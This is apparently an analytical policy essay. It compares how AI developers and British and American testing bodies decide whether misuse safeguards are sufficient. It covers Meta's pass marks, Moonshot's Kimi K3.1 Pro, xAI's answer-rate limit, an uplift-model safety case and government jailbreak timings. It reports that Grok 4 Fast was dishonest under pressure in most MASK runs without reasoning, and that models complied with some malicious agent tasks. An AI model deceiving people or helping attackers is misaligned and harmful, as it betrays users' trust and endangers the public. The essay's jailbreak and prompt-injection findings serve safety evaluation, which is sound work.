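These numbers make the criterion partly falsifiable. If Meta reported 75% in ordinary testing, readers could see that the model had missed the published mark. But Meta calls the numbers an "illustrative example" and may change the test, so it might argue that a different mark applied. Even if a model meets the marks, Meta must also show that the whole system poses no more than moderate risk.

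The pass marks are low. A model could answer one in five of the plainly worded questions unsafely and still pass. A low mark may be justified here because people may have legitimate reasons to ask some of those questions, and a higher mark might block useful biology work. That argument is weaker for the second mark, since a model can pass even if attackers get unsafe answers to 60% of the questions.

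The second mark, "40% against all attacks", is also ambiguous. It could apply to each attack separately, or it could count only the questions that stay safe whichever attack someone uses. Suppose Meta tries two jailbreaks on 100 questions, and each gets unsafe answers to 60 of them. On the first reading the model passes, because 40 questions stay safe against each jailbreak. But the two jailbreaks together could get unsafe answers to all 100 questions, and the model would then score zero on the stricter reading. Only the stricter reading reflects what an attacker with several jailbreaks could do.

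In cybersecurity, Meta is more precise about dangerous abilities than about safeguards. It first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not release it before completing harder tests. This threshold is cautious because a model that succeeds on only about 13% of independent attempts would reach it.

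In the harder tests, Meta may rate a model High if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms. For safeguards, the framework requires only that the released system "consistently" refuse high-risk requests or respond in a low-risk way, and it gives no figure for how often the system must do so.

### Who decides at Meta, and what outsiders see

The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release, request more tests or demand better safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for releases, so it is unclear whether the director can approve one alone. These two executives also assign the initial risk rating and confirm changes to the framework. Employees may report violations anonymously, but the reports go to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

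Meta gives outsiders a preparedness report for each major release. It promises to describe its tests, the attacks it used, how much time and access testers had, and how it decided that the safeguards were adequate. The report must contain "sufficient evidence" to justify Meta's rating of the residual risk. Meta may redact trade secrets and other information where legally appropriate, and will explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

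These promises are much more specific than Google's. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis that covers Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, proposes a useful standard for such documents. Readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Meta has promised material for each step, but outsiders may still be unable to repeat its tests, and Meta involves external experts only "where appropriate".

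### What Meta changed from 2025

In Meta's first framework, from February 2025, the instruction was "Do not release" for models rated High and "Stop" for those rated Critical. The new instructions are "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta can now proceed at every level if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Meta also made it easier for a model to reach these levels. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that made an attack much easier might not have met the old test if the attackers could have succeeded without it.

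Meta's new framework therefore probably covers more models but is less likely to block them outright. Whether this is an improvement depends on how strictly Meta validates its safeguards. Its commitment to publish preparedness reports, also new in 2026, gives outsiders some evidence of this.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Classifiers, monitoring and refusal training offer little protection once a developer releases a model's weights, but the developer can still limit what the model can do. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to perform badly on dangerous tasks. It can also give defenders early access so that they can fix vulnerabilities before attackers get the weights. But early access only gives defenders more time, and attackers may be able to restore missing abilities with further training. They can also paste a technical manual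 into the prompt, which works best when the model lacks particular facts but can still follow difficult instructions.

A developer needs a different kind of red-teaming to show that such measures suffice. For example, it could give specialists the weights, $100,000 of computing power, relevant data and two months, then measure how well the retrained model performs. It would also need a margin for better methods that attackers may develop later, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas it can repair the classifiers on a hosted model.

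Meta's framework comes close to requiring this. For released weights, Meta considers attackers who can retrain the model. Meta also trains the model on the relevant tasks to estimate its maximum capability. Since the risk must still be moderate or lower, refusals alone should rarely be enough. In practice, the model would have to remain unable to contribute substantially to a threat scenario even after retraining. It is unclear from the BioTIER example whether the "typical" attacks include retraining.

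Google's rule is more permissive. A model at a CCL normally needs strong protection against theft of its weights, but Google can waive this if it decides that the benefits of an open release "outweigh the risks". That exception covers only the security requirement so, read literally, the policy still requires the remaining misuse risk to be acceptable. But Google can also consider other public models when it judges that risk, so it could approve an open release of a dangerous model on the grounds that similar weights are already available.

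### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publicly tested this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. In the post, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. It tried to limit the model's hacking skills before releasing them.

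Moonshot noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

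It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

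The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and even that may overstate their effect. The published scores are consistent with a test of just 21 tasks, of which the model solved 19 before the cuts and 17 after, while Kimi K3 solved 7. A larger test could also produce these scores, but if there were only 21 tasks, the difference of two could easily be chance.

Attackers might also retrain the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what they could recover, so the cuts would offer little protection even if they were impossible to reverse. However, the test starts with a disclosed flaw and a hint, so it doesn't show that the model can find unknown flaws by itself.

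Moonshot's main defence was that it didn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. Maier calls this argument serious but points out that outsiders can't check the central comparison, which uses Moonshot's own test.

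Other open models would also be a better baseline than closed ones. A closed model can be better at hacking and still be less useful to a criminal, because its developer can block requests and ban accounts. In Moonshot's results, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. On a 21-task test, though, the difference between the two models would be a single task.

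Refusals would not close the gap. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, according to NIST, the American standards agency. K3 was then far behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for those models. The large improvement on Moonshot's test makes that earlier result much less reassuring for K3.1 Pro.

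The release would probably fail Meta's criterion on this evidence. Under Meta's framework, a model can be High risk if it produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. Moonshot's test doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro qualifies, because the scenario also requires the model to discover the flaw. If it did qualify, Meta would need to reduce the risk to moderate, and an 81% success rate on real exploits gives little reason to think the data cuts achieved this.

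OpenAI's ordinary criterion would be just as difficult to meet if the model reached its High threshold. Removing dangerous knowledge can support a claim of robustness, but here most of the ability remained. OpenAI's other two claims, usage monitoring and trust-based access, can't be supported for downloaded weights. OpenAI might cite DeepSeek to invoke its exception for cases where a competitor is careless, but it would have to say so publicly and argue that the release didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

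Google could accept the same release under its normal rules without showing that the model was bad at hacking. It could cite DeepSeek's model as evidence that the added risk was small, and conclude that the benefits to defenders outweighed the risks of releasing the weights.

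## xAI: a numerical limit on forbidden answers

Under its safety policy from August 2025 to June 2026, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, considered a system fit to deploy if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. This limit is much closer to a measured target than Google's "acceptable" risk, and xAI presented it without the label "illustrative" that Meta gives its pass marks. Anthropic had rejected a numerical target for Claude Opus 4 three months before xAI adopted its limit.

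xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has since dropped the number. While it was in force, the company published only one set of results that bears on it directly.

### Four versions of the policy

In February 2025, xAI published the first version of its policy, a draft that named six tests of biology and hacking knowledge and gave each a placeholder limit, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists average 22.1% on that test. Safeguards would be "adequate only if" Grok's scores stayed within the limits. The draft did not include a numerical limit on forbidden answers.

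The draft didn't specify whether Grok's safeguards would be on during these tests. If they were on, the scores would have had the same weakness as OpenAI's earlier method of rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model. xAI's next big model, Grok 4, would have failed badly without them. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 without safeguards scored above all six example limits, including 60% on the text questions in the virology test.

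The final policy, which took six months instead of the promised three, replaced the limits on knowledge with a limit on answers (xAI, 2025). xAI and SecureBio had built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions, and the company's criterion for deployment was "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". This was an improvement because a knowledge test measures what the model could answer if it never refused, rather than what users can get from the system. The word "maintaining" suggests that the limit continued to apply after release.

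But xAI's policy leaves out most of what a tester would need to know, including how many questions there are, whether testers may use jailbreaks, how often they may retry, and what counts as an answer. xAI had promised in the draft that internal and external red teams would attack Grok's safeguards, but it later removed that promise. It set no numerical limit for cyberattacks, where it relied on ordinary refusals because it judged its models weaker than human professionals, or for nuclear and radiological weapons, where it considered the risk acceptable.

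The policy also let Grok answer dangerous questions from vetted users, or if the information was easy to find online. xAI thought it "conceivable" that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a hacking model for trusted defenders, but the wording covered any type of release. The policy assigned risks to unnamed "risk owners" and didn't specify who approves a release or what happens if a model exceeds the limit. xAI wrote that it "may" publish its results.

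On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced this policy with a framework that it said complied with California's new law on frontier AI. The new framework kept the limit and the exception for benefits word for word. It added a pre-deployment review of test results and safeguards, and periodic audits by the risk owners.

xAI removed the numerical limit from the next version of its framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026. It now applies unspecified "risk acceptance criteria" with a safety margin, consults risk tiers that it doesn't describe, and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). The framework gives no reason for the change.

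In some ways the new version is stricter. It makes acceptable risk an explicit precondition for public release and covers cyberattacks and manipulation as well as weapons. Its section on accepting risk makes no exception for benefits, and its list of possible evidence includes red-teaming and uplift studies. However, xAI could now call it acceptable for a model to answer 8% of restricted questions, which would have exceeded the old limit.

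### What the model cards show

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), appeared on 20 August, the same day as the policy. It gives an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests, and 0.00 to 0.01 when testers added jailbreaks.

These figures are far below 1 in 20, but they come from a different test, whose requests cover many kinds of crime and show clear criminal intent. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists twelve categories, including hacking, illegal drugs and child exploitation, and only one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the categories were equal in size and a model answered 5% of the weapons requests but refused everything else, its overall rate would be about 0.4%. xAI would print that as 0.00,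 even though 5% on the weapons requests is just too high to meet the limit.

The restricted questions are probably also harder to recognise as dangerous, because they include questions about laboratory methods, such as growing viruses in animal cells, that a student might ask for ordinary reasons. xAI used filters to block these topics on Grok 4 but published no figures on how well the filters worked, so the model card doesn't show whether Grok 4 met the limit.

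xAI had described its test of criminal requests as covering six languages, but in November 2025 it disclosed that its earlier model cards had mistakenly reported results for English only. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned before responding and 5% when it didn't. These rates didn't breach xAI's limit, because the test left out the filters and covered different questions from those the limit applies to.

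The Grok 4.1 card also contains the only figures on restricted biology and chemistry that xAI published while the limit was in force. They are miss rates for the input filter, which screens questions before they reach the model. The filter let through 3% of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions. When testers used prompt injection, inserting text designed to mislead the system, it let through 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions.

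Without attacks, Grok 4.1 would have met the limit even if the model answered every question that got past the filter, assuming these were the questions the policy refers to. With attacks, the model would have had to answer fewer than a quarter of the questions that got through to keep the overall rate for biology below 5%, and xAI doesn't report whether it did. The policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to results with attacks, so Grok 4.1 may have missed it.

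xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the limit still applied, is less informative than the card before it. The answer rate for criminal requests was again 0.00, rising to at most 0.02 with jailbreaks. On restricted biology and chemistry, xAI reports only that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests". In November, xAI used nearly the same words but also gave figures. Outside evaluators tested refusals by an early version of the model, but the card doesn't include their results.

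Grok 4.20 did much worse on other tests reported in the same card. In an automated audit, it cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios. On AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks using software tools, it failed to refuse 30% of the time, compared with 14% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) shows a similar gap for a coding model, which answered none of the criminal requests but complied with 17% of AgentHarm tasks.

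### Better figures after the limit had gone

Six weeks after removing the limit, xAI published the kind of results most useful for checking whether its models met it. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused every dangerous request in xAI's biology and chemistry sets. Grok 4.5 had failed to refuse 2.1% of the biology requests and 3.3% of the chemistry requests. All four failure rates are below 5%, so it doesn't look as if xAI dropped the limit because its models couldn't meet it on the company's own questions.

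An outside evaluator, LatchBio, gave Grok 4.6 a harder set of 46 tasks that resembled ordinary research but hid the danger in, for example, mislabelled files or attached data. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the time. It failed to refuse about 41% of the time, roughly eight times the old limit, though a response that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily give useful help.

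xAI reports that no other model in the comparison refused these tasks more reliably. A 5% limit on LatchBio's tasks would therefore have blocked every model tested, while the same limit on xAI's questions would have blocked neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6. The company later announced that Grok 4.7 had set a record on LatchBio's benchmarks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

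In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI also states that the model scored below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but the June framework doesn't give any. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, more than three times the average for expert virologists, so any threshold for that test would have to be higher. The example threshold in the February 2025 draft was 15%.

### What an answer rate can tell

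Even with the right questions, a rate below 5% can mean several different things.

Suppose a tester asks 60 restricted questions and the model answers none. If its true answer rate across all such questions were 5%, it would refuse 60 in a row with a probability of 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. Refusing all 60 is therefore just enough to rule out a true rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. With 30 questions, a model whose true rate was 5% would refuse them all about 21% of the time.

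If the model answers some questions, the test has to be larger. Four answers out of 100 is an observed rate of 4%, which meets the limit, but the true rate could still be almost 9% at the same level of confidence. xAI publishes neither the number of restricted questions nor a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how strongly a reported rate like 3% supports the claim that the true rate is within the limit.

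Retries matter, as they did for OpenAI's Astra. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a forbidden question on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one answer. But the same 5% rate could come from a model that always answers one question in 20 and never answers the other 19. Repeating a question would then achieve nothing, and the danger would depend on which question the model answers. A tester who asks each question only once can't tell these two models apart.

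The most serious problem comes from averaging over attacks. Suppose a tester tries 21 jailbreaks on every question, and 20 never work but one always does. The average answer rate is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, so the model passes because it is below the 5% limit. But an attacker who finds the jailbreak that works can get an answer to every question. If the tester had left out one of the jailbreaks that never work, the rate would be exactly 5% and the model would fail.

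Averages can still be informative if they are low enough. Grok 4.6 gave disallowed help in 0.04% of xAI's standard jailbreak tests, or about 1 in 2,500. If xAI weighted each attack equally, the tests could have included an attack that always worked only if they used more than 2,000 attacks. On StrongREJECT, a public test, the model's rate was 3.9%, so a set of about 26 attacks would be large enough to include one that always worked. The card doesn't report the rate for the most successful attack in either test.

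Finally, the measured answer rate depends on what the grader counts as an answer. A model might refuse but add a useful hint, or comply but give a protocol that wouldn't work. xAI used another model to grade responses to the criminal requests, but its policy doesn't specify who or what grades responses to the restricted ones. If a grader missed half of the dangerous answers, a true rate of 8% would be measured as 4%.

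### What xAI would have had to fix

For the limit to mean much, the policy would have had to fix the set of questions, the attacks, the number of retries, the grading, and who runs the test. It could have done so in a paragraph. For example:

> Outside specialists write 300 questions, some of them disguised as ordinary research, and keep them secret. An outside tester tries each question ten times with each of 20 current jailbreaks. A question counts as answered if any of the ten replies gives at least half the detail that the model would give without safeguards. The model must answer fewer than 15 of the questions under each jailbreak.

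This test would need 60,000 replies, which is feasible if software does most of the grading. Applying the limit to each jailbreak separately avoids the problem with averages. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for xAI to tune its filters to them. The list of jailbreaks would need regular updates for the same reason.

The choice of tester matters even if xAI is honest. The company published results that described English prompts as a test in six languages. The mistake appears to have been accidental, and xAI later disclosed it, but an outside tester running the same prompts might have noticed sooner.

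### Weak evidence of safety, but a limit that xAI could miss

The argument against the limit is that a model could meet it and still be easy to misuse. The test uses a fixed set of questions, but an attacker who fails will try something else and can reuse whatever works. The limit doesn't account for how long it takes to find a good jailbreak or how quickly xAI would fix it. xAI also wrote the limit, chose the questions, ran the test and kept the right to let benefits outweigh the result.

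I think these objections show that meeting the limit was weak evidence of safety.

Exceeding the limit would have been much stronger evidence of danger. A company whose model answers one in five plainly worded questions about making pathogens can't reasonably argue that its safeguards are adequate, and a numerical limit makes that argument harder to make. The limit was also short and public, so anyone could compare it with a published result, which isn't possible with OpenAI's unpublished targets.

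A second limit in the same policy shows how this could work. To reduce the risk of losing control of its models, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI exceeded this very lenient limit within a month. In September 2025, it reported that Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without it. Telling the model to be truthful reduced the second figure only to 54%, and the version xAI deployed didn't include that instruction.

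xAI released the model in both modes. The card doesn't mention the limit or invoke the exception for benefits, and it concludes that Grok 4 Fast presents a "low risk" of misuse and loss of control. Anyone who read the policy and the card together could see that one mode had missed the limit, but the policy attached no consequence to missing it.

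## British and American guidance on testing safeguards

xAI published a limit but very little about the test behind it. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have done roughly the opposite. They advise developers on how to test safeguards, but leave them to decide what result is good enough. The advice is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without penalty.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both began as AI Safety Institutes and changed their names in 2025.

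### The British principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps and includes a template of questions for developers to answer.

A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, and ideally which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. It can take this requirement from its safety policy or usage rules. In the Institute's example, a usage rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. Probably no developer could meet that requirement as worded, because the Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. A developer therefore has to set a weaker requirement, such as stopping most novices, and it decides how much weaker to make it.

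Next, the developer describes its safeguards. Some, such as classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful answers. Others, such as identity checks, prevent attackers from gaining access at all. The Institute also counts measures that keep the other safeguards working over time, such as a programme for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 depended heavily on measures of this kind.

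The developer then gathers evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of questions or automated attacks. The Institute recommends that outsiders either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

Before deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient, the developer also plans how it will reassess them after release, because the decision covers both the evidence and the plan. A company with excellent test results but no way to respond to new jailbreaks shouldn't pass.

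Finally, the developer justifies in writing its belief that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this document and in publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. But the developer still makes the decision, and one that set itself an easy requirement could complete all five steps and release a model that was easy to misuse.

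### NIST's draft

The American guidance covers more ground but is even less definite about safeguards. The latest version of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft from January 2025. It concerns general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, and gives developers seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risks.
2. Plan how to manage them.
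3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of each deployment.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

The objective of mitigating risk before deployment comes closest to a sufficiency criterion. But developers may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk, so two companies with identical models and safeguards could make opposite decisions and both follow the guidance. According to a footnote, some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, and the recommended practices may mainly help a developer make progress toward them.

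NIST also limits the guidance to marginal risk, which brings back the problem of risk creep, unless the developer fixes a baseline.

The draft is more useful on why testing is hard. It describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. Testers may lack a real attacker's time, resources or rare expertise, and imitating an attack with full realism could be dangerous or unethical. These are good reasons to distrust a single test score, but they don't help a developer decide whether safeguards are sufficient if finding a universal jailbreak takes, say, 40 hours.

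### From hours of red-teaming to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could decide whether its safeguards are sufficient for deployment. Some of them work at the AI Security Institute, which argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that thresholds for measured safeguard performance would make release decisions more transparent. The Institute presents the method as one of several possible approaches.

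The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer first converts a phrase like "low risk" from its safety policy into a number, T, the maximum expected harm it will accept from one kind of misuse. It might measure this harm in deaths per year. Clymer and colleagues don't recommend a value for T.

They then define the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and assume that nobody succeeds faster. The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty, and daily updates that train the system against newly discovered jailbreaks.

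Experts write a set of harmful requests covering the main steps of the attack, and red-teamers try to get answers to them. Each answer receives a grade between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots how many requests they have fulfilled over time. Red-teamers earn more if they succeed. They should own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay the release.

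Two adjustments make the test more realistic. Repeated bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a real ban. The developer also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, whereas the experts assume that a novice could use at most three answers a day.

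The developer combines the curves and puts them into an "uplift model". The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f_T(t)* describes how long people keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success, taking into account that some people give up sooner than others.

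The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with T. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

The red-team results enter through a second equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

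Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day, and *E(r)* is the time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Under this equation, safeguards slow a novice down without changing what the novice eventually learns. If 90 requests take 30 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as a novice would have after 30 days without them.

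### An example with numbers

The parameter settings for the paper's simulation are in an online tool. The figures below are invented, except for the two-week minimum and the three requests a day.

Suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Ten give up after 30 days and ten after 90. Without AI, those who stop after 30 days never succeed, and those who stop after 90 each have a 0.1% chance of success. That makes 0.01 expected successes a year, or 100 expected deaths. With an AI assistant without safeguards, the chances rise to 0.2% after 30 days and 2% after 90, so expected deaths rise to 2,200.

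Now suppose the red team finds that evading the safeguards takes two days for every three requests. Novices therefore need three days to make the progress an unguarded user makes in one. Those who continue for 90 days get as far as an unguarded user gets in 30, so their chance of success is 0.2%. Those who stop after 30 days make only ten days' progress, less than the two-week minimum, so they fail. Expected deaths are now 200 a year, 100 more than without AI. If the developer has set T at 150 additional deaths, it can release the assistant.

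The table shows the effect of changing one input. In the second row, a novice who faces no safeguards is assumed to have a 0.5% chance of success after 45 days and almost none after 15.

| Case | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with the assistant | Uplift | Within the limit of 150? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original figures | 100 | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Evasion takes half as long | 100 | 500 | 400 | No |
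| Twice as many attempts | 200 | 400 | 200 | No |
| Safeguards fail completely | 100 | 2,200 | 2,100 | No |

Halving the evasion time quadruples the uplift because novices learn much more in the same 90 days. A developer could discover the shorter evasion time through better red-teaming. But no red team can find out whether 20 or 40 people a year would attempt such an attack. That number also changes the decision, so a developer and a critic who agree about every test result could still disagree about the release.

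### What the experts have to guess

In the safety case, experts estimate how many attempts to cause harm there would be, how much damage a successful attempt would do, how long novices would keep trying, and how likely they would be to succeed without AI. They also use tests of the model's abilities to estimate how much the assistant would help without safeguards and how many requests a novice would make per day. Experts judge whether the test requests represent the steps someone would really take to cause harm, and account for ways of evading bans that red-teamers can't try because they are illegal.

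Some of these estimates can draw on experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet. This is useful evidence of how much the models help, but a feasible plan is only one part of an attack.

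Estimates of attempts and damage are much harder to check. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimates on historical cases, expert opinion and forecasts from comparable events. In one scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

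Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Someone who estimated 300,000 deaths instead would get about 2,600 additional expected deaths from the same change in probability. If the limit were 5,000 additional expected deaths, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but say the developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, but a widely shared jailbreak could help many attackers at once and perhaps encourage new ones. The model also assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes to evade the safeguards. Taken literally, this means very strong safeguards could make an attack less likely than if the assistant didn't exist. A frustrated novice would presumably go back to a search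 engine, so the developer should never let the estimated chance of success fall below the chance without AI.

They call it a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". I think it would still improve on Google's promise of an "acceptable level" if a developer published T and its estimates in advance. Critics could then say which estimate they disputed and whether changing it would reverse the decision. But the method doesn't prevent the developer from choosing a generous T or a convenient expert.

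### When the safeguards get worse

The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release because many more people can now look for jailbreaks. If the model predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues test whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed T because novices still need time to carry out their attacks, so the developer has about two months to spare.

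They call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on their example. A developer whose estimated risk was already close to T would have less time. They leave open how to handle attacks too fast for such a response. They also warn that the method is harder to apply where there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests can easily represent them all.

Companies have published parts of such an argument. AI Lab Watch judged in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had given decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were fairly robust, though not a full safety case. Neither Anthropic's safeguards report for Opus 4 nor OpenAI's framework compares a calculated level of harm with a limit set in advance.

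### What government testers found

CAISI and the AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found weaknesses before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that jailbreak alone would not have stopped similar ones.

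These results complicate Anthropic's own red-teaming evidence, in which universal jailbreaks took outsiders dozens of hours. Anthropic doesn't report how long the government testers needed or how long the restructuring took. Without those times, outsiders can't use the findings in an uplift model.

The British testers began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that they submitted more than a dozen detailed descriptions of vulnerabilities. OpenAI made fixes, and the testers tried again. The Institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker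 through its monitoring and eventually banned them.

CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They concerned attacks on users rather than users seeking dangerous help.

Government testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. Both companies gave them models without safeguards and confidential details about their defences, and OpenAI turned off account bans. Their success therefore doesn't mean that a novice could do the same. But a small team working for a few months can't try everything that millions of users might.

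### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The Institute's most useful public figures measure how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the head of the Institute's red team and published the same month, compares different kinds of requests to a single model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, gives a more recent figure.

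| Reported | System | Requests | Expert effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 | Unnamed leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
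| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model | Hacking advice | About 6 hours | News Times |

The increase from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is large, but the 10-minute test used a publicly known weakness, while the later test required testers to invent a new attack. A novice would probably take much longer to invent an attack, but might not have to if someone else published one. The Institute also warns that its measure doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

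As with Opus 4, how much seven hours matters depends on how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks. If it fixed each one within a day, an attacker as skilled as the Institute's experts would spend about one working day on evasion for every three useful answers. In the invented example above, that is roughly the rate at which the uplift exceeds the limit. The comparison is rough because novices are less skilled and a developer won't notice every jailbreak.

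The six-hour figure for hacking advice may show that developers have improved defences outside biology, but it is hard to compare with the earlier figures because the story doesn't specify whether the testers found a universal jailbreak.

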